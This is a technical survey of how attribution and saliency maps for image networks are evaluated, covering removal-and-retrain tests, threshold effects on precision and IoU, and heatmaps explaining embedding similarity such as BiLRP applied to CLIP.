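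Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied this problem on 10,000 ImageNet photographs in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares and ran a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on the altered photographs. In a photograph of a flatworm, the network's prediction changed to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were black. When they blacked out a random half of every photograph, the predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Predictions also changed quickly when they blacked out the least relevant squares first, so the black squares themselves probably caused much of the change.

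A removal test can fail to distinguish a model's own heatmap from a random one. Jain and colleagues produced heatmaps with LIME, which estimates the effects of image regions by switching them on and off. They then tested a ResNet by removing the regions ranked highest by four different maps: its own, one for a copy trained from a different random start, one for a vision transformer, and a random one. The ResNet's predictions changed at about the same rate in all four cases.

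### Retraining after removal

One early answer was to make the replacement value familiar to the network by training it on altered images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how much unfamiliarity matters. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of the ImageNet test images correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the mean colour. Networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the images, and the original network failed mainly because it had not learned to handle them.

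The ROAR (remove and retrain) test removes the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest from every training and test image, trains new networks on the altered images and measures their accuracy. If the map is good, accuracy should fall sharply, because the most informative pixels are gone. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking, and often did worse. They also did no better than a simple edge filter, which doesn't use the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from many noisy copies of the image, did much better than random.

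Gevaert and colleagues object that ROAR measures what is informative in the data rather than what the original network uses. Suppose a network recognises dogs only by the left ear, and a map correctly marks that ear. Once that ear is removed, a new network can learn to use the right ear, so accuracy hardly falls and the correct map scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model and that redundant features can delay the drop in accuracy. They remove pixels in several stages, up to 90%, so that a sharp drop at a later stage can reveal the redundancy.

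### Filling in removed pixels

Retraining creates a new problem, because the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and removing the marked region leaves a blank area on the same side. The retrained network can infer the side from the blank area, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

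The masks can leak a lot of information about an image's class. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks, which record the pixels a saliency map ranked highest. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

Their remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the removed area harder to recognise. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

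$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, once removing the most important pixels first and once the least important. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a fixed replacement colour and retraining, and 0.61 with ROAD's replacement. ROAD's replacement also raised the correlation between rankings with and without retraining from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining, which cut the time for testing one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. But agreement between rankings doesn't prove that either is right, and some disagreement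 is legitimate because the two removal orders test different things.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a weakness in both ROAR and ROAD. Blurring attribution maps without using the image or the network improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD, even though such blurring cannot add information about the network. This result alone is not decisive, because blurring might still make a noisy map more accurate, as averaging does for noisy measurements.

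In another experiment, which is harder to dismiss, they used ROAR to remove half of each bird photograph, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. Accuracy was 71% with the scattered pixels and 28% with the rectangle, although neither choice used any information about the network. ROAR evidently favours maps that mark compact areas. This may help explain its original results, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed scattered pixels.

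ROAD fills a large removed area with a smooth patch, which can still look unusual. It may restore a small area almost unchanged if the surrounding pixels predict it well, and the output then stays high even if the network uses that area.

### Masking attention in transformers

Vision transformers process an image as a set of patch tokens, so a region can be removed more directly, without a replacement colour. One can drop the region's tokens at the start, or use an attention mask that prevents the other tokens from attending to them in any layer.

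Jain and colleagues found that a small vision transformer often kept its original prediction when they dropped many of its tokens. When the prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. The test with four LIME maps also worked properly on this network, since removing the regions ranked highest by its own map changed the most predictions, while removing those ranked highest by the ResNet's map or the random map had little effect. Retraining the transformer on images with half the patches missing barely changed these results, which suggests that missing patches had not disrupted it much before retraining.

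Attention masking does not help with ordinary convolutional networks and cannot test details smaller than a patch. The masked input is also still unusual for a transformer that was not trained on incomplete images. The remaining tokens encode their positions, so the network could in principle infer the outline of the gap. The retraining result suggests that this matters little for the transformer in that study, but other transformers may differ.

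### Four replacements on breast MRI scans

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested how much the replacement for a removed region matters for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They used 1,022 scans labelled as no lesion, benign or malignant, and set aside 116 for testing. The network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly and found 53% of the malignant cases.

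One study compared seven attribution methods. Grad-CAM and its variant HiResCAM use gradients and activations. The other five use the transformer's attention weights: last-layer attention, attention rollout, Grad-SAM, gradient attention rollout and GMAR. The deletion test removed patches in steps of 5% and used four replacements: black, white, the darkest value in the scan, and attention masking. The black and white values were far outside the range of the test scans.

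The deletion areas for the five methods that explain a particular class were as follows, with lower values being better:

| Removal order | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
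| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

(The paper also gives GMAR's area with attention masking as 0.445, without explaining the difference.)

When regions are removed with black patches, Grad-CAM scores 0.347, barely better than the 0.355 for a random order (lower is better). With attention masking, Grad-CAM scores 0.336 and the random order scores 0.512, so almost all of the difference between the two tests comes from the random order. Black patches seem to ruin the prediction wherever they are placed, so even a random order appears to find the important regions. The black-patch scores fit this explanation, since both are close to 0.333, the average over the three classes for a network that gives the same answer to every scan.

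Filling patches with the darkest value in the scan separated Grad-CAM from the random order almost as well as attention masking did. Much of the problem with black patches may therefore come from the extreme value used for black.

Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of the methods depends on what replaces the removed regions. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout swap places, but this could be noise, because their scores never differ by more than 0.01 and their confidence intervals overlap. The gap between the better maps and a random order is much stronger evidence that the replacement matters.

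Last-layer attention and attention rollout give the same map for every class, so Poolpol and colleagues compared them separately. With attention masking, the deletion area was 0.407 for last-layer attention and 0.413 for rollout. For a fairer comparison, they also averaged the other methods' maps over the three classes. This raised Grad-CAM's area from 0.336 to 0.475, so a large part of its advantage had come from class-specific information.

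The network's modest accuracy does not invalidate these comparisons, because a faithful map should also explain a network's mistakes. But the study covers only one network and one task, so the methods' ranking may not hold for stronger models.

### Training maps to pass the test

Ra-NEM, the pixel-ranking method of Møller and colleagues, optimises the deletion and insertion curves directly. It had the best average score, but its lead varied between classifiers. The scores, again insertion area minus deletion area, were:

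| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt) |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.456 (integrated gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

NEMt is an earlier method that also trains a second network. The leads on ResNet50 and ViT were not statistically significant by the paper's standard.

If a classifier's output collapses when a few pixels turn black, the resulting high score does show how the classifier responds to those altered images. Møller and colleagues argue that if the curves measure a desirable property, optimising them is a principled way to produce maps. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the more general argument that, for every such measure, some search procedure finds the explanation with the best possible score, so any test can also serve as a method. But a high score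 may then show only how thoroughly a method searched for a high score.

Some of Ra-NEM's results suggest that it learned more than the details of the test. Møller and colleagues trained one version using only random noise as the replacement. It scored 0.465 on ConvNeXt, almost the same as the full method, although the test used zeros and blur. They also counted how many pixels they had to set to zero before the predicted class changed. On ResNet50, this took 16.8% of the pixels on average with Ra-NEM's ranking, compared with 24.2% with RISE's. The pixel count is still a removal test, so it shares most of the weaknesses of the curves.

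Another check, in which Møller and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights, is less informative than it looks. The maps changed almost completely, which the researchers take as evidence that the maps depend on how the classifier works. But randomising the weights also scrambles the activations that the second network uses as input, which would change the maps even if they had never been good explanations.

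*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) warns that a trained explainer can also predict the answer itself and encode it in its choice of pixels, rather than select the pixels that matter to the model. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how easy this is with language models. Explanations of film-review classifications scored well on a test designed to detect such encoding, although the procedure that built them used nothing from the model except its predicted labels.

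Because the classifier is fixed, Ra-NEM's second network could use only responses that the classifier already has, such as a tendency to label a pattern of black squares as a crossword puzzle. A ranking that produced such a pattern could raise the probability of "crossword puzzle" without showing which parts of the original photograph mattered. Training with several replacement values makes this harder, but the published checks do not rule it out. Stronger evidence would come from a removal method not used in training, such as attention masking on the ViT, or from tasks in which the important region is known in advance. In such tasks, deletion rankings do not always match the known answer.

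## How precision depends on the thresholds applied to the maps

A removal test can produce a map of functional importance, such as an occlusion map. Measuring how well an attribution map or a visual saliency map matches it is harder, because the maps contain continuous values on different scales. A statement like "60% of the salient area is important" is meaningless without a threshold for each map, above which an area counts as "salient" or "important". Different thresholds can produce very different percentages for the same pair of maps.

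### From heatmaps to sets of pixels

The usual procedure is to keep the pixels above a threshold in each map and count how many the two sets have in common. A percentile threshold keeps a fixed proportion of the pixels, such as the top 10%. A fraction-of-maximum threshold keeps every pixel whose value is at least a set fraction of the map's highest value, such as half.

A threshold set at a fraction of the maximum value keeps more of a diffuse map than of a peaked one, while a top-percentage threshold keeps the same share of both. Suppose an image has 100 patches. In a peaked map, one patch has the value 1, nine have 0.4 and the rest have 0.1. In a diffuse map, the values fall evenly from 1 to 0.6. A threshold at half the maximum keeps one patch of the peaked map and all 100 of the diffuse one, while a top-10% threshold keeps ten patches of each.

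A percentile cut makes maps easy to compare, but it ignores how far the selected pixels stand out. It returns ten patches even if the map is almost flat and their order is mostly noise. A fraction-of-maximum cut lets the selected area vary with the map, but a single extreme pixel can determine it. The best fraction also differs between images. In *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025), which locates objects in radar images, a cut at 45% of the maximum gave a good box around one object, but other images needed other thresholds. For that object, a cut at 30% included too much background, and cuts above 45% covered only part of the object.

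Many researchers first rescale each map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. Whether a pixel passes a fixed threshold then depends on the map's minimum as well as its maximum. Take a pixel with the value 0.1 in a map whose maximum is 0.4. If the minimum is −0.1, the pixel rescales to 0.4 and falls below a threshold of 0.5. If one spot elsewhere lowers the minimum to −0.4, the same pixel rescales to 0.625 and passes.

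In *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) found that in many real maps, a few very low values raised all the other normalised values, so almost the whole image counted as the object. On bird photographs, one method's localisation score varied between 58.1 and 67.9 depending only on the normalisation, even with the best threshold for each version. A percentile cut on a single image avoids this problem because rescaling doesn't change the order of the pixels.

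Another option is to keep the strongest pixels that together hold a chosen share of the map's total, as in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019). The area kept again depends on the map, because a peaked map reaches that share with fewer pixels than a diffuse one.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

Let $H$ be the set of highlighted pixels, $T$ the set of pixels that the target map marks as important, and $N$ the number of pixels in the image. The basic measures are

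$$\text{precision} = \frac{|H \cap T|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|H \cap T|}{|T|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap T|}{|H \cup T|}$$

Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that are important, and recall is the share of important pixels that are highlighted. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the overlap between the two sets by the total area they cover, so both false alarms and misses lower it.

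The base rate $b = |T|/N$ is the share of all pixels that are important. A random map has precision $b$ on average, so dividing a map's precision by $b$ gives its gain over chance.

Suppose a saliency map and an importance map each rank the same 100 patches. With the ten most important patches as the target, the base rate is 0.1:

| Salient patches kept | Important patches among them | Precision | Recall | Precision / base rate |
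|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 8.0 |
| Top 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 6.0 |
| Top 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| Top 40 | 9 | 0.225 | 0.90 | 2.25 |

With the 40 most important patches as the target, the base rate is 0.4:

| Salient patches kept | Important patches among them | Precision | Recall | Precision / base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.125 | 2.5 |
| Top 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.225 | 2.25 |
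| Top 20 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.425 | 2.125 |
| Top 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.75 |

Precision ranges from 22.5% to 100% across the two tables, even though both use the same two maps. For the ten most salient patches, loosening the threshold for functional importance raises precision from 60% to 90%, but the ratio of precision to chance falls from 6 to 2.25.

Loosening the target from the ten most important patches to the 40 most important cannot lower precision, because the larger set includes the smaller one. So higher precision against a looser target is no evidence that the saliency map matches functional importance more closely.

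Precision cannot exceed 1, so the gain over chance cannot exceed $1/b$, where $b$ is the base rate. This limit is 10 for the strict target and 2.5 for the loose one. The top five salient patches are all important under the loose target, so they reach its maximum gain of 2.5, yet their gain for the strict target is 8.0. To allow for the different limits, we can calculate the fraction of the distance between chance and perfect precision that the map covers, $(\text{precision} - b)/(1 - b)$. For the top five patches, this is 0.78 with the strict target and 1 with the loose one. Readers can calculate both measures from the precision and the base rate.

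IoU also depends on the size of the target. When both maps keep ten patches, the IoU is 6/14, or 0.43, while two random sets of ten would have an IoU of about 0.05. When both keep 40, the IoU rises to 28/52, or 0.54, but random sets would reach about 0.25.

### Relative risk

Relative risk compares the highlighted pixels with the rest of the image. It is how many times likelier a highlighted pixel is to be important than one that isn't highlighted:

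$$R = \frac{P(T \mid H)}{P(T \mid \text{not } H)}$$

If both maps keep the same top share $t$ of the pixels, relative risk can be converted into precision. Let $p$ be the precision. Important pixels make up a share $t$ of the image, and those inside the highlighted area make up $tp$, so $t(1 - p)$ lie outside it. The area outside is $1 - t$, which gives

$$R = \frac{p}{t(1-p)/(1-t)} = \frac{p(1-t)}{t(1-p)}$$

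Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{t}{t + (1-t)/R}$$

In the example with the top ten patches of both maps, six of the ten highlighted patches are important, compared with four of the other 90. The relative risk is 0.6 / 0.044 = 13.5, and the formula gives the precision of 0.60. With the top 40 of both maps, 28 of the 40 highlighted patches are important, compared with 12 of the other 60, so the relative risk is 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 and the precision is 0.70. Relative risk falls to about a quarter of its earlier value even though precision rises, because the looser thresholds also make important patches more common outside the highlighted area.

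Truong and colleagues compared a gaze model's maps with their own maps of what matters for human comparisons. The average relative risk also fell as they loosened both thresholds, from 13.0 for the top 5% to 6.9 for the top 15%. Putting these averages into the formula gives precisions of 41% and 55%, but the formula is exact only for single images. Applied to an average relative risk, it overstates the average precision whenever the relative risk varies between images, and here it varied a lot. For example, two images with relative risks of 1 and 25 also average 13, but at a 5% threshold their precisions are 5% and 57%, which average 31%.

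### Averaging over thresholds

A precision-recall curve plots one point for each threshold on the highlighted map, from strict to loose, while the target stays fixed. At the last point, the whole image is highlighted, so recall is 1 and precision equals the base rate.

Average precision summarises the curve in one number. It weights the precision at each cut by the recall that the cut adds:

$$\text{AP} = \sum_l \text{precision}_l\,(\text{recall}_l - \text{recall}_{l-1})$$

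In the example, average precision is about 0.55 for the strict target and 0.70 for the loose one, using only the four cuts in the tables and the full image. Average precision doesn't require choosing a threshold for the saliency map, but the target still needs one. A random map would score about 0.1 on the strict target and 0.4 on the loose one, so readers still need the base rate to interpret the result.

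This measure became prominent in weakly supervised object localisation, where researchers train a network only on labels such as "duck" and then threshold its class activation map (CAM) to draw a box around the duck. Many papers used a fixed threshold, often 0.2 on the rescaled map, and reported steady progress over the original CAM method. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, suspected that much of this progress came from the thresholds. Some newer methods produced more spread-out maps, which gave better boxes at the fixed threshold but hardly better ones when each method used its best threshold. They retested five newer methods on three datasets, using measures that don't depend on a fixed threshold and giving every method the same number of annotated images for tuning. CAM had the highest average score, 64.5, and the others scored 0.5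 to 3.7 points lower.

When average precision is calculated by pooling the pixels of many images at each threshold, it still depends on how each map was rescaled. Kim and colleagues raised CAM's score on one dataset from 60.0 to 61.4 by changing only the normalisation. Calculating average precision separately for each image would remove this effect.

*Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) compared seven attribution methods on 500 photographs of skin, using lesion outlines as the target, and averaged intersection over union (IoU) over thresholds. At a threshold of 0.3 on the rescaled maps, XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over image regions, ranked first with an IoU of 0.278, and LIME ranked fourth with 0.157. At a threshold of 0.7, XRAI fell to 0.148, and LIME ranked first with the same 0.157. LIME's score stayed constant because it marks whole segments of the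 image.

Aksoy's claim that the threshold can alter rankings by "over 200 percentage points" is misleading, because the figure describes a change in the score of one method, plain integrated gradients. Its average score over all thresholds was 32.9% lower than its score at a threshold of 0.3 and 202.7% higher than its score at 0.7, a difference of 235.6 points. It came last at all three thresholds in the comparison, so its rank did not change. The change in which method ranked first is better evidence that thresholds matter. Averaging IoU over 19 thresholds also doesn't remove the dependence on scale. Squaring every value in a rescaled map keeps the pixels in the same order but leaves fewer of them above each threshold, so the average changes.

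Measures called "accuracy" can also depend on a threshold. Localisation studies often count a box as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 50%, so boxes with an IoU of 1% and 49.9% are counted as equally wrong. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) points out that a reported accuracy of 98.45% made localisation on one set of bird photographs look almost solved, although localisation measured by IoU itself was only 73.12%.

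### Measures without a cut

The pointing game needs no threshold because it uses only the highest point of a map. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, count a hit if that point falls on or within 15 pixels of an object of the named class, and report the share of hits. Their contrastive method, which subtracts the evidence against a class from the evidence for it, pointed most accurately. But it failed on 57.0% of images when the task was to draw a box around the main object, compared with 38.7% without the subtraction, because its maps usually covered only the most distinctive part of the object.

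The share of attribution inside a mask is calculated from the whole map. Wang and colleagues call this measure the energy-based pointing game. It is the sum of the map's values inside the object's box divided by the sum over the whole map. A uniform map's score equals the fraction of the image that the box covers, which is again the base rate. They left out images in which the object filled more than half of the frame, because even a uniform map would score above 50% on them.

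This share is a case of soft precision, which weights each pixel by its attribution instead of counting it as in or out. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, define it, along with a matching soft recall, to test maps against networks that they built by hand. If $a_j$ is the attribution of pixel $j$, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and $g_j$ is 1 for important pixels and 0 for others, then

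$$\text{soft precision} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad \text{soft recall} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|}$$

Soft precision needs no threshold on the attribution map, but it depends on the map's exact values. Suppose a map gives 1 to each of ten important patches and 0.1 to each of the other 90. The ranking is perfect, but soft precision is only 10/19, or 0.53, because the 90 small values add up to 9. Squaring the values lowers each 0.1 to 0.01 and raises soft precision to 0.92 without changing the ranking. A low score can therefore mean that a map ranks unimportant patches above important ones, or only that it gives small values to many unimportant patches.

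Measures that don't use a threshold can also give conflicting results. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of training a vision transformer to give consistent maps. One method raised the pointing-game score from 0.866 to 0.884 but lowered the share of attribution inside the object from 0.740 to 0.713.

The measures depend on thresholds and scale. All of them also require a threshold on the target, unless someone has already drawn its boundary.

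| Measure | Cut on the highlighted map | Can change if values are rescaled in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, recall, IoU or relative risk with a percentile cut | One | No |
| The same measures with a fraction-of-maximum cut | One | Yes |
| Average precision for one image | All | No |
| IoU averaged over fractions of the maximum | Many | Yes |
| Pointing game | None | No |
| Share inside a mask, soft precision | None | Yes |

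### Object outlines as targets

All of these measures compare a map with a target, and the meaning of the score depends on how the target was made. If it was made by removing regions and rerunning the network, the score is evidence of faithfulness. The pointing game and the share inside a box normally use an object's outline as the target, so they measure how well a map locates the object. The same is true of average precision in the localisation studies and of Aksoy's IoU.

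Choe and colleagues explain why the evidence for a class can differ from the object's location. Photographs of ducks contain a lot of water and few visible feet, so water can be stronger evidence for "duck" than feet are. A map that ranked the evidence correctly would then score water above feet, so no threshold could separate the duck from the background.

Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that coarse maps also limit precision. If each cell of a map covers 32 by 32 pixels and a tumour covers 16 by 16, highlighting the one correct cell gives a precision of 25%. Combining maps from several layers, some of them finer, raised their pointing-game score by 21 points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest.

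In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) compared how well models' saliency maps matched object outlines with how the models behaved. They added noise to either the object or the background and measured how much accuracy each model lost. ResNets trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to fool a network, relied much more on the background, relative to the object, than ordinary ResNets did. Yet when they thresholded the models' Grad-CAM maps at half the maximum, the average IoU with the object outlines was similar across models, so the IoU scores alone would not have shown this difference.

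### What to report with a precision score

A precision score should be reported with the base rate and the thresholds for both maps, including whether each threshold is a percentile or a fraction of the maximum. A percentile threshold on the target fixes the base rate, but with a fraction of the maximum or an object outline, the base rate varies from image to image. This variation can affect scores. In Aksoy's results, Grad-CAM's average IoU was 0.046 on small lesions and 0.171 on large ones, and some of that increase would occur even with a random map.

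Studies should report the spread across images as well as the average, because the average can combine near-perfect overlap on some images with none on others. In Truong and colleagues' comparison at the 5% cut, the relative risk had a mean of 13.0 and a standard deviation of 22.1.

A random map is too easy a baseline because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. In Zhang, Lin and colleagues' pointing game, always choosing the centre of the image scored 69.5% on one set of photographs, while layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1% with one of the networks. Choe and colleagues used a blurred spot at the centre of every image as their baseline. Its average precision was 46.7 on a dataset where CAM scored 60.5 and SmoothGrad, a gradient-based method, scored 39.6 on a ResNet.

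The equivalent baseline for a precision score is a central region with the same area as the highlighted set. In the 100-patch example, six of the ten most salient patches are among the ten most important, which is six times the number expected by chance. If five of the ten patches nearest the centre were among the ten most important, most of the map's precision could be due to photographers centring their subjects.

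## Which regions drive the similarity between two embeddings

A region's importance for a similarity score depends on the other image, so each comparison needs its own heatmap. In a photograph of an angler holding a fish, for example, the fish may account for most of the similarity to a picture of a trout, and the angler's face for most of the similarity to a portrait.

Attribution methods designed for classifiers still work on the similarity between two images if one image is held fixed, because the similarity then depends only on the other. Integrated gradients, for example, can divide the similarity score among the other image's pixels. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) therefore goes too far in stating that integrated gradients do not apply to models that compare two embeddings. However, the resulting map doesn't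 show which region of one image matches which region of the other.

### Splitting the score into pairs of regions

Many networks build an embedding by averaging the vectors in their last layer, one for each region of the image. Let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be these vectors for the first image and $b_1, \dots, b_m$ those for the second. The embeddings are the averages $v$ and $v'$, so their dot product is

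$$v \cdot v' = \frac{1}{nm} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_i \cdot b_j$$

Each term belongs to one pair of regions. Adding up all the terms that involve region $i$ of the first image gives that region's share:

$$M_i = \frac{1}{n}\, a_i \cdot v'$$

The shares add up exactly to the dot product. Dividing them by the lengths of the two embeddings gives shares of the cosine. The map depends on the other image because the formula contains $v'$.

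Suppose the angler photograph has only two regions, the face with the vector (3, 0) and the fish with (0, 1). Its embedding is their average, (1.5, 0.5). Suppose also that the trout picture has the embedding (0, 1) and the portrait has (1, 0). The angler photograph's dot product with the trout picture is 0.5, all of it from the fish, and its dot product with the portrait is 1.5, all of it from the face.

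### A region with no attribution and a large effect

The face contributes nothing to the dot product with the trout picture, but setting its vector to zero raises the cosine from 0.32 to 1. The embedding changes from (1.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.5), which points in the same direction as the trout picture's embedding, (0, 1). The dot product stays at 0.5, but the cosine rises because it divides by the embedding's length, which falls from 1.58 to 0.5.

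| Comparison with the trout picture | Face (3, 0) | Fish (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the dot product | 0 | 0.5 |
| Share of the cosine | 0 | 0.32 |
| Cosine after setting the region to zero | 1 | 0 |
| Functional importance for the cosine | −0.68 | 0.32 |
| Gradient of the cosine times activation | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Each region's share of the similarity score is calculated with the embedding's length held fixed, but removing a region also changes that length. In a real network with 49 or more regions, removing one region usually changes the length only slightly. The change can be large if the region has unusually large activations or if many regions are removed together. A region marked zero on a similarity heatmap can therefore still affect the cosine.

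The gradient of the cosine, in the last row of the table, comes closer for the face. It accounts for the length, so it correctly gives the face a negative value, but the value is too small in magnitude because the gradient measures only local sensitivity.

### Similarity heatmaps and activation decomposition

Two studies introduced this decomposition for image comparisons in 2019. In *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks*, Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless (2019) used it to produce one heatmap for each image. They also adapted it to networks that keep the maximum of each feature map instead of the average, by assigning the whole value to the position where the maximum occurs. They judged the heatmaps by looking at examples. In one, the heatmaps for two hotel rooms with similar embeddings highlighted matching lamps on the headboards.

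*Visual Explanation for Deep Metric Learning* (Zhu, Yang and Chen, 2019) keeps the individual pairs of regions, one from each image, so a user can select a point in one image and see what it matches in the other. In one failed search for a person wearing red shoes, the pairwise map showed that the network had matched the shoes to a red purse.

Zhu and colleagues tested their overall maps on bird photographs by drawing a box around the highlighted area. With the best threshold for each method, the box was correct for 50.6% of the images with the decomposition and 16.7% with Grad-CAM applied to the cosine. Ignoring the embedding's length when computing the gradient raised Grad-CAM's figure to 48.3%. Human raters also preferred the decomposition. Both tests measure plausibility, and neither involves removing parts of the image. As the example shows, the length is part of how the cosine behaves,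 so a map that ignores it may locate birds better but be less faithful.

Zhu and colleagues trained a network to match street-level panoramas with aerial photographs, then used the maps to estimate how far each aerial photograph had been rotated. The pairwise maps came within 3.5 degrees of the true rotation for over 16% of 8,884 test pairs, compared with under 12% for the overall maps. Both methods usually failed, but the difference suggests that the pairwise maps contain some extra information about which places correspond.

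*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) proposes a simpler version that calculates the cosine between every region of one image and every region of the other, then links the best matches. The cosines of these links do not add up to the similarity score, because cosine ignores the length of each region's vector. For example, two patches of sky with short vectors could match perfectly and contribute almost nothing to the score.

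### BiLRP

The decomposition stops at the network's last layer, where each vector already contains information from a large part of the image. BiLRP, which *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduced, continues back to the pixels. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes shares of an output backwards through a network, to pairs of units. In practice, one runs ordinary relevance propagation separately for every number in the embedding and multiplies the results:

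$$B_{ij} = \sum_k R_i^{(k)}\, R_j'^{(k)}$$

Here $R_i^{(k)}$ is the relevance of pixel $i$ in the first image to the $k$-th number of its embedding, and $R_j'^{(k)}$ is the same for pixel $j$ in the second. The result is a table with a value for every pair of pixels, one from each image. Researchers usually sum these values over patches and draw them as lines between the two images. BiLRP explains the dot product, so it too omits a region's effect on the embedding's length.

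### Text, logos and people as causes of similarity

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel et al., 2024) uses BiLRP to find out why networks trained without class labels rate images as similar. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. A network may likewise be correct to rate two images as similar, but do so because of irrelevant features.

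The study covered four networks. CLIP learned to give photographs and their captions similar embeddings, and PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned to give similar embeddings to two altered crops of the same photograph.

PubMedCLIP's similarity between two chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from text-like annotations on the films. For two photographs of garbage trucks, CLIP relied on a text logo in the corner of the images, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the truck. For photographs of people holding fish, CLIP relied on the faces, SimCLR and Barlow Twins on the bodies, and a network trained with class labels mostly on the fish.

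Kauffmann and colleagues then looked for consequences. They trained simple classifiers on the embeddings to distinguish eight kinds of truck or 16 kinds of fish, and measured accuracy on altered or selected test images:

| Network | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added to all | Fish, original | Fish, with people | Fish, without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
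| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The truck results are strong evidence that the logo affects CLIP's output. Adding it to every photograph lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 points and the other networks' accuracy by less than one point, as expected from the heatmaps. More than half of CLIP's errors on these photographs were incorrect predictions of a garbage truck, compared with under 15% for the other networks. In a two-dimensional plot of CLIP's embeddings, photographs with and without the logo formed separate clusters.

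Kauffmann and colleagues also removed the five feature maps in an early layer that responded most to text. CLIP's accuracy was then 85.2% on the original trucks and 85.0% with the logo. Removing 20 feature maps lowered both figures to 81.2%, presumably because some of them also help CLIP recognise trucks.

The fish results are harder to interpret because the subset with people contains different photographs and Kauffmann and colleagues reweighted its classes. Some of the drop may therefore have nothing to do with people. Even the network trained with labels lost 4.3 points on the photographs without people. Barlow Twins is the clearest case, because it did much worse with people than without them, while the network trained with labels did slightly better with them. The errors also fit the heatmaps. In over 70% of their errors, SimCLR and Barlow Twins wrongly predicted one of the six fish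 that most often appear with people, compared with 55.4% for the network trained with labels.

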